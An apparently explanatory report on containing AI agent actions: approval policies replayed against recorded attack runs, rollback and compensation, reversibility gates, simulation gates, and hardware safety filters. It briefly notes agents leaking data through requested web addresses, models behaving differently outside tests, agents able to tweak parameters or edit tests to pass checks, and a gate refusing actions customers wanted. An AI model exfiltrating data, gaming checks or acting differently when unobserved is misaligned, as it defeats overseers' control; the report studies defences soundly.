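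The researchers then applied several approval policies to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from two public test suites and worked out which tool calls each policy would have paused for approval. The simplest comparison was a read/write rule, which pauses for changes and lets reads through. Their own guard also tracks what the agent has read. Once a session has read any data, the guard treats every call that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list.

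| Policy | Attack actions paused, out of 29 | Pauses in 1,209 benign runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pause only for high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Read/write rule | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Session guard, with web pages counted as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |

The last row matters most because all 11 extra attack actions depend on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. That is a reasonable choice, since an agent can put private data in the address it requests, but Zhai and colleagues list fetching a web page among the actions that change nothing. All 11 cases also come from one group of tasks, set in a simulated version of Slack.

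The attacker's goal was met in 47 runs, but the researchers could link it to a particular action in only 29, so the 29 actions are a selected sample. The researchers also replayed the recorded calls instead of rerunning the agents, so the results don't reflect what an agent might have done differently after a person refused an early action. The replay shows where the guard would have asked for approval, but it does not show whether a person would have given the right answer. Both the guard and the read/write rule would pause about 1.6 times per benign run, so approval fatigue would be a concern with either.

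### When a colleague has worked on the file since

Restoring an old copy can cause new damage. Suppose the agent enters a wrong temperature in a shared heating protocol at 10:00. At 11:00 a colleague adds a paragraph warning that one of the probes reads low. At noon the chemist notices the wrong temperature and restores the copy saved before 10:00, which corrects the temperature but deletes the warning.

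Waghmare and Sufi tested this case with four versions of a text file and three recovery methods:

- Restoring the whole saved copy erased the later paragraph every time.
- A cautious method restored the copy only if the file hadn't changed since the agent's edit. It preserved the colleague's paragraph, but it also left the agent's mistake in place for somebody to fix.
- A three-way merge compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file. It removed the agent's edit and kept the new paragraph.

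When the colleague edited the same line as the agent, the merge also stopped and left the file unchanged. Software can't determine whether the colleague was correcting the agent's figure or building on it.

A test that only compared the result with the original file would have rated the first method a complete success. The same thing happened with a database, where deleting a table the agent had created restored the exact starting state but also removed a row somebody else had added to the table. In git, the standard undo command removed the colleague's newer commit and left the agent's in place. A recovery test therefore has to check both that the mistake is gone and that everyone else's later work is still there. These experiments made the changes one after another, so they don't cover changes a colleague makes during the rollback.

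### Compensation

When exact restoration is impossible, a second action may offset the first. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a systematic way to do this for database transactions that last too long for the database to keep everything locked until they finish. Their solution, the saga, divides a long transaction into short ones, T₁ to Tₙ, and pairs each with a compensating transaction, C₁ to Cₙ. If step k fails, the system runs the compensations for the completed steps, usually in reverse order from Cₖ₋₁ back to C₁.

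Suppose the chemist's agent reserves a spectrometer (T₁), orders a reagent (T₂), and then tries to book a technician (T₃), who is away. The agent cancels the order (C₂) and then releases the spectrometer (C₁), working backwards because later steps can depend on earlier ones. This roughly restores the laboratory's original state, but the laboratory has paid a cancellation fee, and another chemist who wanted the spectrometer may have made other plans.

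Undoing steps in reverse order works best when the steps ran in a clear order. The design in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) therefore waits for each external call to finish before starting the next, which makes recovery simpler but slows the agent down.

Compensations can also fail. The supplier might refuse the cancellation, or the agent might have permission to place orders but not cancel them. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) addresses the permission problem by including compensation in the original policy, so a rule that allows an action also allows the agent to reverse it. It also notes that when several agents act at once, compensating for one agent's steps may require coordination with the others.

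In a conventional saga, a programmer writes each compensation in advance. An agent often makes up its workflow as it goes, so the compensations have to be worked out too. Edward Chang and Longling Geng's SagaLLM (2025) uses a language model for this. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises the approach because the model has to identify both the compensating tool and its inputs, and could invent either. An agent that cancels the wrong order while trying to recover adds a second error to the first. RAC instead works from a log of what the agent did.

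The person requesting a rollback also needs to know what it will leave behind. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents TaskVM, a system for agents that operate ordinary applications through the screen. Before a rollback, TaskVM previews the steps it would reverse and flags any effect it can't compensate for automatically. It restored the earlier state in four of six applicable trials. Two agents without TaskVM restored it in none of theirs because they had no restore command. Six trials are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that a rollback function can fail even in a test built to include it.

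### Looking for a way back before acting

A saga begins recovery after something has failed. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that searches for a recovery path before the agent acts, and refuses the action if it can't find a good one.

A person first writes down how each tool's effects can be reversed, and assigns a confidence w between 0 and 1 to each entry. An exact inverse scores w. An inverse that works only under some condition scores w if the condition holds at that moment, and 0 otherwise. A compensation scores w × (1 − loss), where the loss stands for something like a cancellation fee. An action that uses something up for good, or has an irreversible effect outside the system, scores 0. POLAR then gives the whole recovery path π the score of its weakest step:

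φ(π) = min φ(u), taken over every step u in π

The version that Kang and colleagues tested blocks anything that scores below 0.80. A booking whose compensation has w = 0.95 and a loss of 0.1 scores 0.855 and goes ahead. Adding one irreversible step lowers the score to 0. But because the score is a minimum, it doesn't reflect how small losses add up. Ten such bookings would also score 0.855, although the agent might have to pay ten cancellation fees.

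Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. POLAR raised the average task score in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. The clearest gains were on the airline tasks, where the four weaker models' scores rose by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two strongest models did worse on those tasks with POLAR. One of them, gpt-oss-120B, also fell from 0.455 to 0.213 on the shop's tasks.

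These scores measure whether the agent completed the customer's task, so they can't show how much harm POLAR prevented. They do show that refusing actions simply because they are hard to reverse can reduce task completion. A customer may want such an action, and POLAR's score doesn't account for what the customer has authorised. Reversibility is therefore probably more useful for deciding which actions need a second look than for deciding which ones an agent should never take. POLAR also has a mode that asks the customer to confirm, but Kang and colleagues report comparative results only for the mode that refuses.

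### Drafts and delays

If nobody can undo an action, developers can still postpone it. The simplest way is to have the agent produce a draft. For example, the agent can rewrite or delete an email in a drafts folder until somebody sends it.

*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that share a memory. In its example, one agent looks up order 841 and notes that it is eligible for a refund. If the lookup was wrong and another agent acts on the note, the company pays money it doesn't owe. MemTX keeps each new note as a draft, normally hidden from other agents, until it passes checks on its evidence, its period of validity, its consistency with other notes and the status of the notes it relies on. While relevant drafts are unresolved, MemTX blocks irreversible calls such as the refund. If somebody withdraws the note after the refund has gone out, MemTX can only log the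 refund as "leaked".

Li and colleagues tested nine methods with five models on 90 scripted cases, a third of which were legitimate tasks that a method should not block. Only MemTX avoided harmful actions with every model. Li and colleagues designed the cases around the failures that MemTX addresses, so other kinds of failure might produce a different result. MemTX also gives each tool a fixed label, reversible or irreversible, so it can't represent a refund that the company could cancel until it settles.

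A delay window holds an approved action for a set time before carrying it out. Gmail's "Undo Send", for example, holds a message for a few seconds. Unlike a draft, which waits until somebody releases it, a delayed action goes ahead unless somebody cancels it. The delay is useful only if a person or a program is likely to notice a mistake in time. A few seconds is enough if the sender immediately spots a wrong recipient. If a company checks its accounts overnight, a payment would have to wait until morning for that check to help. A system can also delay deletions by keeping files in a recycling folder for a month before erasing them.

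Developers can also move irreversible steps towards the end of a task, as Zhai and colleagues recommend. Suppose an agent is planning an event and books the venue at step 4 of 12. If the organiser changes the date at step 10, the agent has to cancel the booking and redo whatever depended on it. If the agent had left the booking until step 11, it would have had nothing to cancel, though somebody else might have booked the venue first.

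When a request changes partway through a task, Zhai and colleagues' method finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request and returns to the step just before it. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, the results were about as good as those from starting again, which discarded 14.6 times as many completed steps. Each change in the test contradicted the agent's first compensable action, but real users change their minds in less orderly ways.

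### Spending caps and gradual release

A cap limits the damage from actions that can't wait and from mistakes that get through a delay. Waghmare and Sufi suggest a pre-approved budget for R2 actions, where the cost of compensation is known in advance. For bookings, the cap would naturally apply to total cancellation fees, because the company would lose that amount if it reversed every booking. Their replay did not include such a budget, so it doesn't show how many approval requests one would save.

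A cap has to cover the total as well as each action. An agent with a limit of $100 per payment can still make a thousand payments. Even the daily cap of $100 in Brooker's example would allow a loss of $700 if nobody noticed the fault for a week. Caps on the number of messages or deletions work similarly, but they protect less when the first message or deletion can do most of the harm, as when an agent limited to one email a day sends out the customer list.

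Gradual release limits how many people a mistake reaches. It suits an action that affects many users in the same way, such as a new refund rule or a change to a website. The company first applies the change to a small share of users (often called the canary group), compares their results with everyone else's, and extends the change if nothing has gone wrong. With 50,000 customers and a 1% release, a fault reaches at most 500 people before the company can stop it. Withdrawing the change protects the other 49,500, but customers who have already received the wrong refund will still need compensation.

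A small group also gives weak evidence about rare faults. If a fault affects one customer in 10,000 at random, the chance that none of the 500 will encounter it is 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, or about 95%. If the change is then extended to everyone, the fault would affect around five customers. That may be acceptable if the fault delays a refund, but unacceptable if it publishes a customer's medical records.

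## What can a simulation establish before hardware is touched?

Delays, caps and gradual release limit the damage from a wrong action, while a simulation gate is meant to catch the mistake before the action takes effect. The gate runs the proposed action in a model and allows it only if the predicted result stays within set limits. For example, the chemist's gate could run each heating schedule on the simulated flask and block any that takes the liquid above 95 °C. The agent then learns which limit the schedule broke and can try another schedule.

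Engineers also use simulation to test a whole control program, which roboticists call a policy. They run the policy many times under varied conditions and use the results to decide whether to try it on hardware. A simulation can be good enough to show which of two policies is better and still make a poor gate, because approving a heating schedule requires predicting what will happen in a particular flask.

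### D-World, a gate for a two-armed robot

*D-World* (Wen and Wang, 2026) describes a simulation gate for a robot that handles household objects. One language-model agent, SENSE, turns camera images into a simulated copy of the scene, called a digital twin, and another, PLAN, tries out movements in it. The agents' programs run in a sandbox without network access, and only the harness can send movements to the robot.

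The system works in a cycle:

1. SENSE writes the twin, and a physics check reports anything implausible, such as two objects occupying the same space or an object with nothing holding it up. SENSE has to correct the error from the images, and may not simply move the object until the check passes. It also lists the quantities it is unsure of, with a range for each.
2. PLAN simulates several movements and proposes the first part of one, called a chunk, which can last up to about a minute. It also states what the chunk should achieve.
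3. The harness runs the chunk in the twin, starting from the robot's measured position. The chunk passes if it respects the robot's limits and the simulated result meets PLAN's expectations. If it fails, PLAN has two chances to repair it. Two consecutive rounds without an approved chunk end the attempt.
4. The robot carries out the chunk while a monitor compares the measured positions of its hands with the predicted ones. A difference of 3 cm raises an alert, and 10 cm stops the robot.
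5. PLAN compares the outcome with the prediction and corrects the twin before the next chunk. If no correction explains the difference, SENSE rebuilds the scene.

PLAN could explain away an error by changing whichever number was convenient. The harness therefore tests each change to a physical parameter by replaying the latest chunk. If eᵢ is the difference between the twin's prediction and measurement i, the harness accepts the change only if

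eᵢ(with the change) ≤ eᵢ(without it) + εᵢ

for every measurement it can compare, where εᵢ is a tolerance for that measurement. A change can't improve one prediction by making another much worse. But the test covers only the latest chunk, so the revised twin may fit earlier ones less well.

Wen and Wang tried the system on two tasks, putting a towel aside and toasting bread. In one attempt, the twin predicted that the gripper would lift a slice of bread out of its rack, so the chunk passed the gate, but the real slice stayed in the rack. PLAN reduced the bread's thickness in the twin from 20 mm to 12 mm. The replay then reproduced the slip, and the error in the bread's predicted distance from the camera fell from 201 mm to 11 mm. In another case, raising the simulated support inside the toaster slot by 2 cm reduced the same kind of error from 22.4 mm to 1.5 mm. Both times the robot carried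 out its next chunk without a rebuild.

D-World is slow. One towel task took about an hour, almost all of it spent waiting for the language model. A rebuild took about 20 minutes and a planning call 3 to 6 minutes, while the robot moved for only seconds per chunk. The system therefore suits objects that stay where they are. Wen and Wang report no success rates and have not yet compared it with alternatives. Their examples show the cycle can recover from an error, but not how often it does or how many bad movements the gate catches.

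### Why D-World's gate can approve a bad movement

The failed lift passed because the gate checks a movement against a single set of estimates. PLAN can also test the movement in twins with other plausible values, and Wen and Wang prove when such tests would carry over to the real robot. Each test measures the margin by which the movement meets a requirement, such as the gap between the bread and the edge of the slot. Some error may remain even with the best parameter values. If those values lie within the stated ranges, and the margin exceeds that error for every combination of extreme values, the real movement will meet the requirement too.

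For example, if the bread's thickness and position are both uncertain, four combinations need testing. If γ were 2 mm, a smallest gap of 3 mm would be enough. The proof also assumes that the parameter values that pass form a convex region, roughly one without holes or dents, which a simulator doesn't guarantee. Establishing γ also requires measurements from the real robot. D-World leaves this test to PLAN's discretion.

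Some quantities, such as friction, are hard to judge from an image, so the robot may have to touch the object first. Wen and Wang work out when such a probe saves time. If the planned movement would succeed with probability q, probing first is worthwhile when

q < 1 − C_probe / C_fail

where C_probe is the time for the probe and the resulting update to the twin, and C_fail is the time lost if the movement fails. If a failure would cost 25 minutes and a probe 5, the robot should probe whenever the chance of success is below 80%. If the update requires a 20-minute rebuild, so that the probe costs 24 minutes in all, the threshold falls to 4%. The formula assumes that the probe itself can't fail. That is reasonable for nudging a slice of bread, but less so for an unfamiliar chemical.

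PLAN's expectations are another weak point, much like tests that a coding agent can edit. They might require the bread to end up in the gripper without requiring it to be uncrushed. Neither the gate nor the monitor limits contact force. Only a position error stops the robot, and a wrong gripper opening raises an alert only when it is off by half the gripper's range.

The model may also be wrong even if it runs without errors. *MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that builds simulations in Abaqus, a program engineers use to calculate how structures respond to loads. The agent makes each change on a temporary copy of the model. It first checks that the software runs, then reads back numbers and inspects rendered images to see whether the model represents the intended physics. It commits the change only after these checks.

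MarkovSim also asks the engineer for missing information before it starts. Without that step, a language model asked to simulate a cube under compression made up the cube's size, stiffness and load. On six benchmark problems with three runs each, MarkovSim passed 16 of 18 runs. An AI system played the engineer in these tests, so a real engineer's answers might lead to different results.

### Why realistic images are not enough

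Roboticists call the difference between simulated and real behaviour the sim-to-real gap. Its size depends on which part of the simulation a claim relies on, so Singh and colleagues require separate evidence for each channel, including vision, contact, timing and the network.

A simulator may supply clean images when the real camera blurs as the arm moves. It must also model contact, which depends on properties such as stiffness, friction and finger force. A simulated cup can look exactly like the real one and still have the wrong stiffness. Testing a policy on realistic images can therefore show that it will probably recognise the cup, but gives no evidence about how hard the gripper will squeeze it.

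Many simulators advance in fixed steps and deliver every command promptly, so they can misrepresent the timing on a real robot, where a correct command that arrives late can make the movement unstable. Running the control software on a desktop computer doesn't rule out such delays, because the robot's own processor may slow down when hot. Network faults have a similar effect, since a few lost messages may leave the controller acting on an old position while hardly changing the traffic statistics.

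*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) also argues that developers should not assume a simulator is useful because it looks realistic. It argues for validating the simulator with paired measurements from simulation and reality. (A VLA, or vision-language-action model, is a policy that turns images and written instructions into movements.)

### A gripper that passes and then crushes the object

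Suppose a gripper picks up a thin plastic cup in all of 1,000 simulated attempts, then crushes the first real one. Singh and colleagues list six kinds of assumption that connect a test result to a claim about deployment, and each suggests something to check:

- Fidelity: the simulated fingers may have been softer than the real ones, so that they pressed less hard.
- Coverage: every simulated cup may have had the same wall thickness, and every command may have arrived on time.
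- Observability: the log may have recorded whether the cup reached the shelf but not the force on it. Some of the 1,000 successes may already have involved too much force.
- Containment: a crushed cup costs nothing in simulation. Before the first real attempt, the engineers needed a force limit that worked independently of the policy.
- Transfer: the engineers may have assumed that simulated results would hold for this gripper without comparing the two. They also had to assume that the policy would behave the same way outside a test, which some AI models do not.
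- Governance: the person who approved the hardware trial may have seen a success rate of 100% but no list of what the simulation left out.

Another 100,000 simulated attempts would improve coverage only if the engineers also varied the cups and the delays, and even then they would not fix the problem with the fingers.

Singh and colleagues examine a similar claim, that a policy with high simulated success is safe for work beside people. They give a "moderate" grade to the evidence that ordinary task results carry over to reality, assuming that the developers have compared the two. Contact, timing and resistance to attack are graded "weak" if nobody has tested them, so under the weakest-link rule the whole safety claim is weak. They also graded families of test environments against demanding deployment claims, and none received "strong" for sensing, machine behaviour or transfer. These grades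 are the researchers' own judgments, but they suggest that the problem affects much more than grippers.

### Paired comparisons

*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard way to measure transfer in robot manipulation. Its test suite, SIMPLER, recreates real tasks in simulation, so researchers can run the same policies in both settings and see whether the results agree. One version, visual matching, makes the simulated scene closely resemble the real one, while another, variant aggregation, combines results from several variants of the scene. Researchers still use the suite. For example, *GIFT* (2026), a study of how to adapt manipulation policies, ran SIMPLER tasks for two robots, including picking up a drinks can, opening drawers and stacking blocks.

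Studies usually report Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, which measures how closely the simulated and real success rates follow a straight line. A value of 1 is a perfect fit. However, r can be high even when the policy that does best in simulation is not the best in reality. Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 70% and 30% of real attempts, but in 60%, 65% and 20% of simulated ones. The correlation is 0.96, yet the second policy comes first in simulation.

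Researchers therefore also use mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). As *SimFoundry* (2026) explains, this measure finds the largest real performance gap between each policy and any other that the simulation ranks on the wrong side of it, then averages these gaps over all the policies. In the example, the gap is 10 points for each of the first two policies and 0 for the third, so the MMRV is 6.7 points, or 0.067.

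Neither measure shows whether the simulated success rates are too high or too low. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a study of surgical robot policies, measures this with the mean bias error, the average of the simulated rate minus the real rate. In the example it is −11.7 points.

Developers have reported several such comparisons since 2025, mostly of their own simulators. The comparisons appear in *MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark for robot manipulation, and in *RobotArena ∞* (2025), *PolaRiS* (2025), *WorldComposer* (2026) and *DREAM* (2026).

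| Study | What it compared | Agreement between simulation and reality |
|---|---|---|
| *RobotArena ∞* | Three policies on one task, putting a carrot on a plate | Two succeeded in both settings and one failed in both |
| *PolaRiS* | Six pairs of real and simulated scenes at two institutions, with 20 real runs per policy in each | Strong correlation, according to its developers |
| *WorldComposer* | Four policies on three tasks, at several levels of difficulty | r = 0.91 |
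| *DREAM* | Three policies on two tasks | r = 0.98 and 0.99, with the policies in the right order on both tasks |
| Peng and colleagues | Three policies in four settings, with 30 real and 30 simulated runs for each combination | r = 0.91 for completing the task, 0.88 for completing it safely, 0.09 for breaking a safety rule |

These results support using simulation to choose which policy to try on hardware. But the samples are small. When a correlation is based on only three policies, a simulator that ranked them at random would get the order right one time in six. Larger comparisons are laborious because researchers have to reproduce the objects, textures and camera positions. *RobotArena ∞* points out that these comparisons also require the real-world trials that developers built the simulators to avoid.

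Simulated success rates are less reliable than the rankings. In *DREAM*, simulated success was 7 to 14 points below real success in every case but one. A gate that relied on those rates would reject some policies that work. Other simulators overestimate success, which is worse for safety. Because the direction of the error varies between simulators, engineers can't apply a standard correction.

Peng and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence for a gate, because they measured safety separately from success. They wrote rules, such as closing a jar before lifting it or not knocking anything over, for 200 simulated household tasks, and a program checked every step against the rules. For the policies they trained on these tasks, between 6% and 21% of successful runs broke a rule, and a test that recorded only success would have missed these violations.

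They then repeated two kinds of task on a real robot arm. Simulation had ranked the three policies correctly by safe completion in all four settings, but its violation rates had almost no relation to the real ones. The unsafe behaviour seen in simulation also appeared on the robot. In both, one policy opened a drawer only after knocking over an object.

The comparison is limited because the real scenes only approximately matched the simulated ones, and a person judged the real runs while software judged the simulated ones. In simulation, no policy broke a rule on the standard versions of one of the two kinds of task, so there may have been little variation for a correlation to detect. The result shows that a correlation of 0.91 for task success is weak evidence about safety, but it doesn't prove that simulation can never predict how often a robot will do something unsafe. A simulation may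 reveal a kind of accident that engineers should prevent, but they need other evidence to estimate how often it will happen.

### Learned world models as test environments

The simulators above mostly use equations that people wrote. A world model instead learns from recordings to predict what a camera would see after each movement of the robot. Developers can test a policy by having it act on the images the model predicts.

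World models are attractive for scenes that are hard to describe with equations. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) tested a world model on four tasks, including threading a rope along a route and sweeping up a pile of material. The researchers ran four kinds of policy, at several points in their training, from 20 starting positions per task in both the model and the real world. They report that scores in the model correlated strongly with real-world scores on every task, though they were slightly higher. World models can also generate many realistic variations of a scene without anyone building each one by hand. These can include rare and dangerous events that nobody would stage with a real robot.

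However, Singh and colleagues observe that a collision generated by a world model may look convincing but violate conservation laws or show a motor doing something it can't do. The developers of Cosmos, a family of world models for robotics, report inaccuracies of this kind in scenes with a lot of contact. A conventional simulator can also have the wrong friction, but an engineer can look up the number and correct it. A learned model has no separate number for friction because its assumptions are spread across its weights. Someone who tampers with those weights could also change the test without touching the policy.

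A world model and a policy may also have the same blind spots. If both learned from recordings in which no cup broke, the policy may squeeze too hard and the model may show the cup surviving. The 20 starting positions in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* came from the range the model had trained on, so the strong correlations don't show how it would handle unfamiliar scenes. Shared blind spots weaken the argument from rare events, because those are the events the recordings are least likely to contain. Generated accidents can suggest what to test, but a gate that relies on them would need an independent check of the forces, such as measurements or a conventional physics engine.

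### A digital twin as a path to the plant

The twin in D-World lasts for one task, and D-World's agents can reach the robot only through the harness. An industrial digital twin usually represents a particular machine or site and receives data from it for years. The data can make the twin's predictions more accurate, but the connection may let an action in the model affect the real plant.

Suppose the chemist's twin logs in to the heater's controller to read the temperature, and the same login can also change the target temperature. An agent experimenting in the twin could then heat the real flask by mistake. The chemist can prevent this with a read-only login, kept outside the agent's sandbox like any other credential.

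Bad data from the plant can also corrupt the model. If a faulty probe or an attacker sends readings that are 10 °C too low, the twin will adjust to them, and the gate may approve a schedule that overheats the flask. The log would look complete, but its temperatures would be wrong. A replaced sensor or a different sampling rate can have the same effect and is less obvious. Singh and colleagues recommend recording where the data come from, authenticating the source, and tracking how far the twin's predictions drift from measurements. These records help only if someone has decided how much drift should suspend the gate's approvals.

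Disconnecting the twin would remove the path to the plant, but the model would gradually go out of date. A sensible compromise would be to let the agent explore in a disconnected copy, then test its final proposal at the gate in an up-to-date twin that the agent can't modify.

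## What changes when a command reaches real hardware?

Once a heating schedule has passed the simulation gate, the chemist's program can send the real heater the same message it sent the simulated one. Suppose the message tells the heater to warm the flask by 1.0 °C per second, and a fault holds it in a queue for 40 seconds. In a software-in-the-loop test, the simulated flask heats up at the wrong time, and the chemist restarts the run. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the late message switches on a real heater under a flask that may already be near its limit. Singh and colleagues point out that a delayed message that would only corrupt simulated state in a software test can reach a powered actuator (a device such as a motor, valve or heater that turns a signal into a physical effect) in a hardware test. The agent and its software may be identical in both tests, so the extra protection has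 to come from the equipment around them.

### Preparing the bench

A machine with little energy can do little damage, however wrong the command. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so halving a robot arm's speed cuts its kinetic energy by three quarters. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots. The 2025 edition has lighter requirements for Class I robots, whose arms weigh at most 10 kg, push with at most 50 newtons (about the weight of 5 kg) and move no faster than 250 mm per second. The chemist can apply the same principle by fitting a heating element too weak to bring the flask to a boil within a minute. The heater also stands in a guarded cell, and the flask still contains only water.

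The device also needs an explicit command contract that defines a valid command. For the heater, the contract might specify the units, the permitted range, who may send a command, when the program issued it and how long it stays valid. The heater's own controller, not the agent, should enforce these terms. Requiring units would catch some versions of the agent's earlier confusion between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

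Expiry matters more on hardware because the liquid keeps changing while a message is delayed. PROFIsafe, an industrial protocol for safety messages, numbers each message, adds a checksum and runs a watchdog timer. If no valid message arrives in time, the receiving device goes to its safe state, so a broken connection leads to a stop. An NVIDIA warehouse safety system similarly discards camera events that arrive too late. Expiry times work only if the sender's and receiver's clocks are synchronized. If the heater's clock runs 30 seconds behind the sender's, a 30-second-old command will look new. A watchdog avoids this problem by measuring the gap between messages on the receiver's own clock.

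The emergency stop must not pass through the software it is meant to stop. Singh and colleagues describe a stop command stuck in the same blocked queue as everything else. A conventional stop button instead opens a contactor, an electrically operated switch that cuts the machine's power. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses for comparison a Siemens reference design in which two monitored contactors have a calculated rate of 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour.

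An independent safety system also needs its own sensors and power supply. If the heater's thermal cut-out and controller share a probe, a fault in that probe can disable both. NVIDIA's robot computer runs its safety logic on a separate part of the processor with its own power, clocks and connections.

### Testing the hand-off

Engineers can cause faults deliberately before they let the agent use the device. Singh and colleagues recommend injecting stale commands and delayed execution, recording how the relay responds, and checking that recovery can't silently restore unsafe authority. On the heater bench, that could mean four tests:

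- Hold a valid command until it has expired, then deliver it. The controller should refuse it and log the refusal.
- Deliver a command on time, but keep the controller too busy to act on it. The controller should check the command's age again just before switching on the heater.
- Block the message queue and press the stop button. The engineers measure how long the relay takes to cut the power, and how long the flask then goes on warming from the heat left in the plate.
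- Disconnect the network, reconnect it, and do the same with the power. The heater should stay off until a person resets it, and the reset should discard any old commands.

The last test is easy to overlook because automatic recovery is usually useful in software. Some messaging systems deliver all queued messages as soon as a connection returns. On hardware, this could restart a movement that somebody had just stopped. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 includes a restart interlock among its safety functions. Ding and colleagues use one in a test cell for a walking humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. After any stop, an operator has to clear the cause and acknowledge it on a control panel before the robot can move again.

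Their cell also shows why engineers should time the whole stop as well as the relay. A light curtain, a row of light beams, detects anyone entering the open side. A safety controller then sends the robot a wireless stop message.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| The light curtain detects a person | 11 ms |
| The signal reaches the safety controller | 4–10 ms |
| The controller completes a cycle | 15–40 ms |
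| The wireless message arrives | 30–39 ms; the watchdog acts within 192 ms if it doesn't |
| The robot's computer handles the message | 5–20 ms |
| The robot comes to a balanced standstill | 300–1,000 ms |

The longest times add up to about 1.1 seconds, or almost 1.3 if the wireless link fails and the watchdog has to act. The standard ISO 13855 uses this total to set the minimum distance S between the curtain and the hazard:

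S = K × T + C

K is the speed at which a person might approach, T is the total stopping time, and C allows for how far a hand could reach through the beams before they detect it. With K at the standard walking speed of 1.6 metres per second and T at 1.1 seconds, S is at least 1.76 metres. The whole cell is only 3 by 1.5 metres. The robot may also be walking towards the person, so Ding and colleagues restrict its route and speed. A faster network would shorten the delay only slightly, because the robot's own movement accounts for about nine tenths of it.

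Ding and colleagues cut communication in four ways, three times each. The robot stopped without falling in all twelve trials, taking 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging for a feasibility study, but twelve trials are too few to rule out rare falls. A full curve of stopping distance against speed remains future work.

### Correcting a command before it takes effect

An emergency stop ends the run, which is excessive if the agent requests slightly too much heat. A runtime safety filter sits between the agent and the actuator, passes safe commands unchanged and alters unsafe ones as little as possible. Many filters use a control barrier function. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for automated laboratories, sets out the mathematics behind these functions.

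Let x be the state of the system, such as its temperature, and let h(x) be a number that measures the distance from the limit. The safe set contains every state in which

h(x) ≥ 0

Checking h at the current moment isn't enough, because a system can be inside the limit and moving too fast to stay there. The barrier condition therefore restricts how quickly a command u may reduce h:

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −γ h(x)

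Here ḣ is the rate of change of h, and γ is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. Far from the limit, h may fall quickly. At the limit, it may not fall at all. If the system starts in the safe set and the condition always holds, the system stays there. When the agent requests a command u_AI, the filter sends the nearest command that meets the condition:

u* = the u that minimises ‖u − u_AI‖², subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −γ h(x)

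Take a flask with a limit of 80 °C and a temperature T of 76 °C, so h = 80 − T = 4. The flask loses 0.1 °C per second to the room, so a heating rate u changes its temperature by u − 0.1 and changes h by 0.1 − u. With γ at 0.1 per second, the condition becomes

0.1 − u ≥ −0.1 × 4, so u ≤ 0.5

The filter cuts the agent's request from 1.0 °C per second to 0.5. The cap falls as the flask warms, to 0.2 °C per second at 79 °C and 0.1 at 80 °C, which is just enough to replace the lost heat. If the agent keeps requesting the maximum, the distance from the limit after t seconds is 4e^(−0.1t) °C, so the flask reaches about 78.5 °C after ten seconds and never passes 80 °C. With a larger γ, the filter would intervene later. At 1 per second, it would not reduce the request until the flask reached 79.1 °C.

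Suppose the probe reads 3 °C low. The flask is really at 79 °C, where the correct cap is 0.2, but the filter still calculates 0.5. At every step, the filter's calculation is correct for the temperature it receives. The reading approaches 80 °C as the liquid approaches 83 °C, and the log shows no violation. If the engineers know that the probe may be wrong by up to 3 °C, they can add 3 °C to every reading before calculating h. This restores the protection, but if the probe is accurate, the chemist can then heat the flask only to 77 °C.

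The proof also assumes that the filter updates continuously. If the heater held the rate of 0.5 after losing contact with the filter, the flask would warm by 0.4 °C per second and reach the limit in ten seconds. The command therefore has to expire in less than ten seconds.

The filter also needs an actuator strong enough to keep the system safe. If the reaction began to warm the flask by 0.6 °C per second on its own, the condition at 76 °C would require u ≤ −0.1, but a heater can't cool the flask. Engineers have to decide in advance what the system does when no available command meets the condition. For example, it could switch on a cooling pump.

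### Learned models behind a filter

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) placed a barrier filter behind π0.5, a vision-language-action (VLA) policy. An AI model names the object the arm is most likely to hit, and software fits an ellipsoid around it. The filter then keeps a second ellipsoid, around the gripper, from overlapping the first. In 1,600 simulated attempts at household tasks, the share without a collision rose from 17.1% to 68.9%. Task success rose from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the arm less often knocked obstacles in front of its target.

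Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper can't hit the obstacle if the ellipsoids fully enclose both. Yet 31% of the attempts with the filter included a collision. They mainly blame perception errors, such as the software picking the wrong object or underestimating its size. Other parts of the arm also had no protection. They ran the filter on a real arm too, but published those results only as a video, without counts.

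In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) extended the design to the wrist and forearm, using a total of five ellipsoids, and added a tracker to follow a moving obstacle. The policy takes 177 milliseconds to produce ten movements. The filter then takes about 2 milliseconds to check each movement just before the arm carries it out. Agarwal tested the system on a physical SO-101 arm with four tasks, such as putting a sugar cube in a cup while somebody carried a bottle or box across the arm's path.

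| Outcome on the physical arm | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| The arm touched the obstacle | 11 of 16 attempts | 3 of 16 attempts |
| The arm placed the object | 13 of 16 attempts | 11 of 16 attempts |

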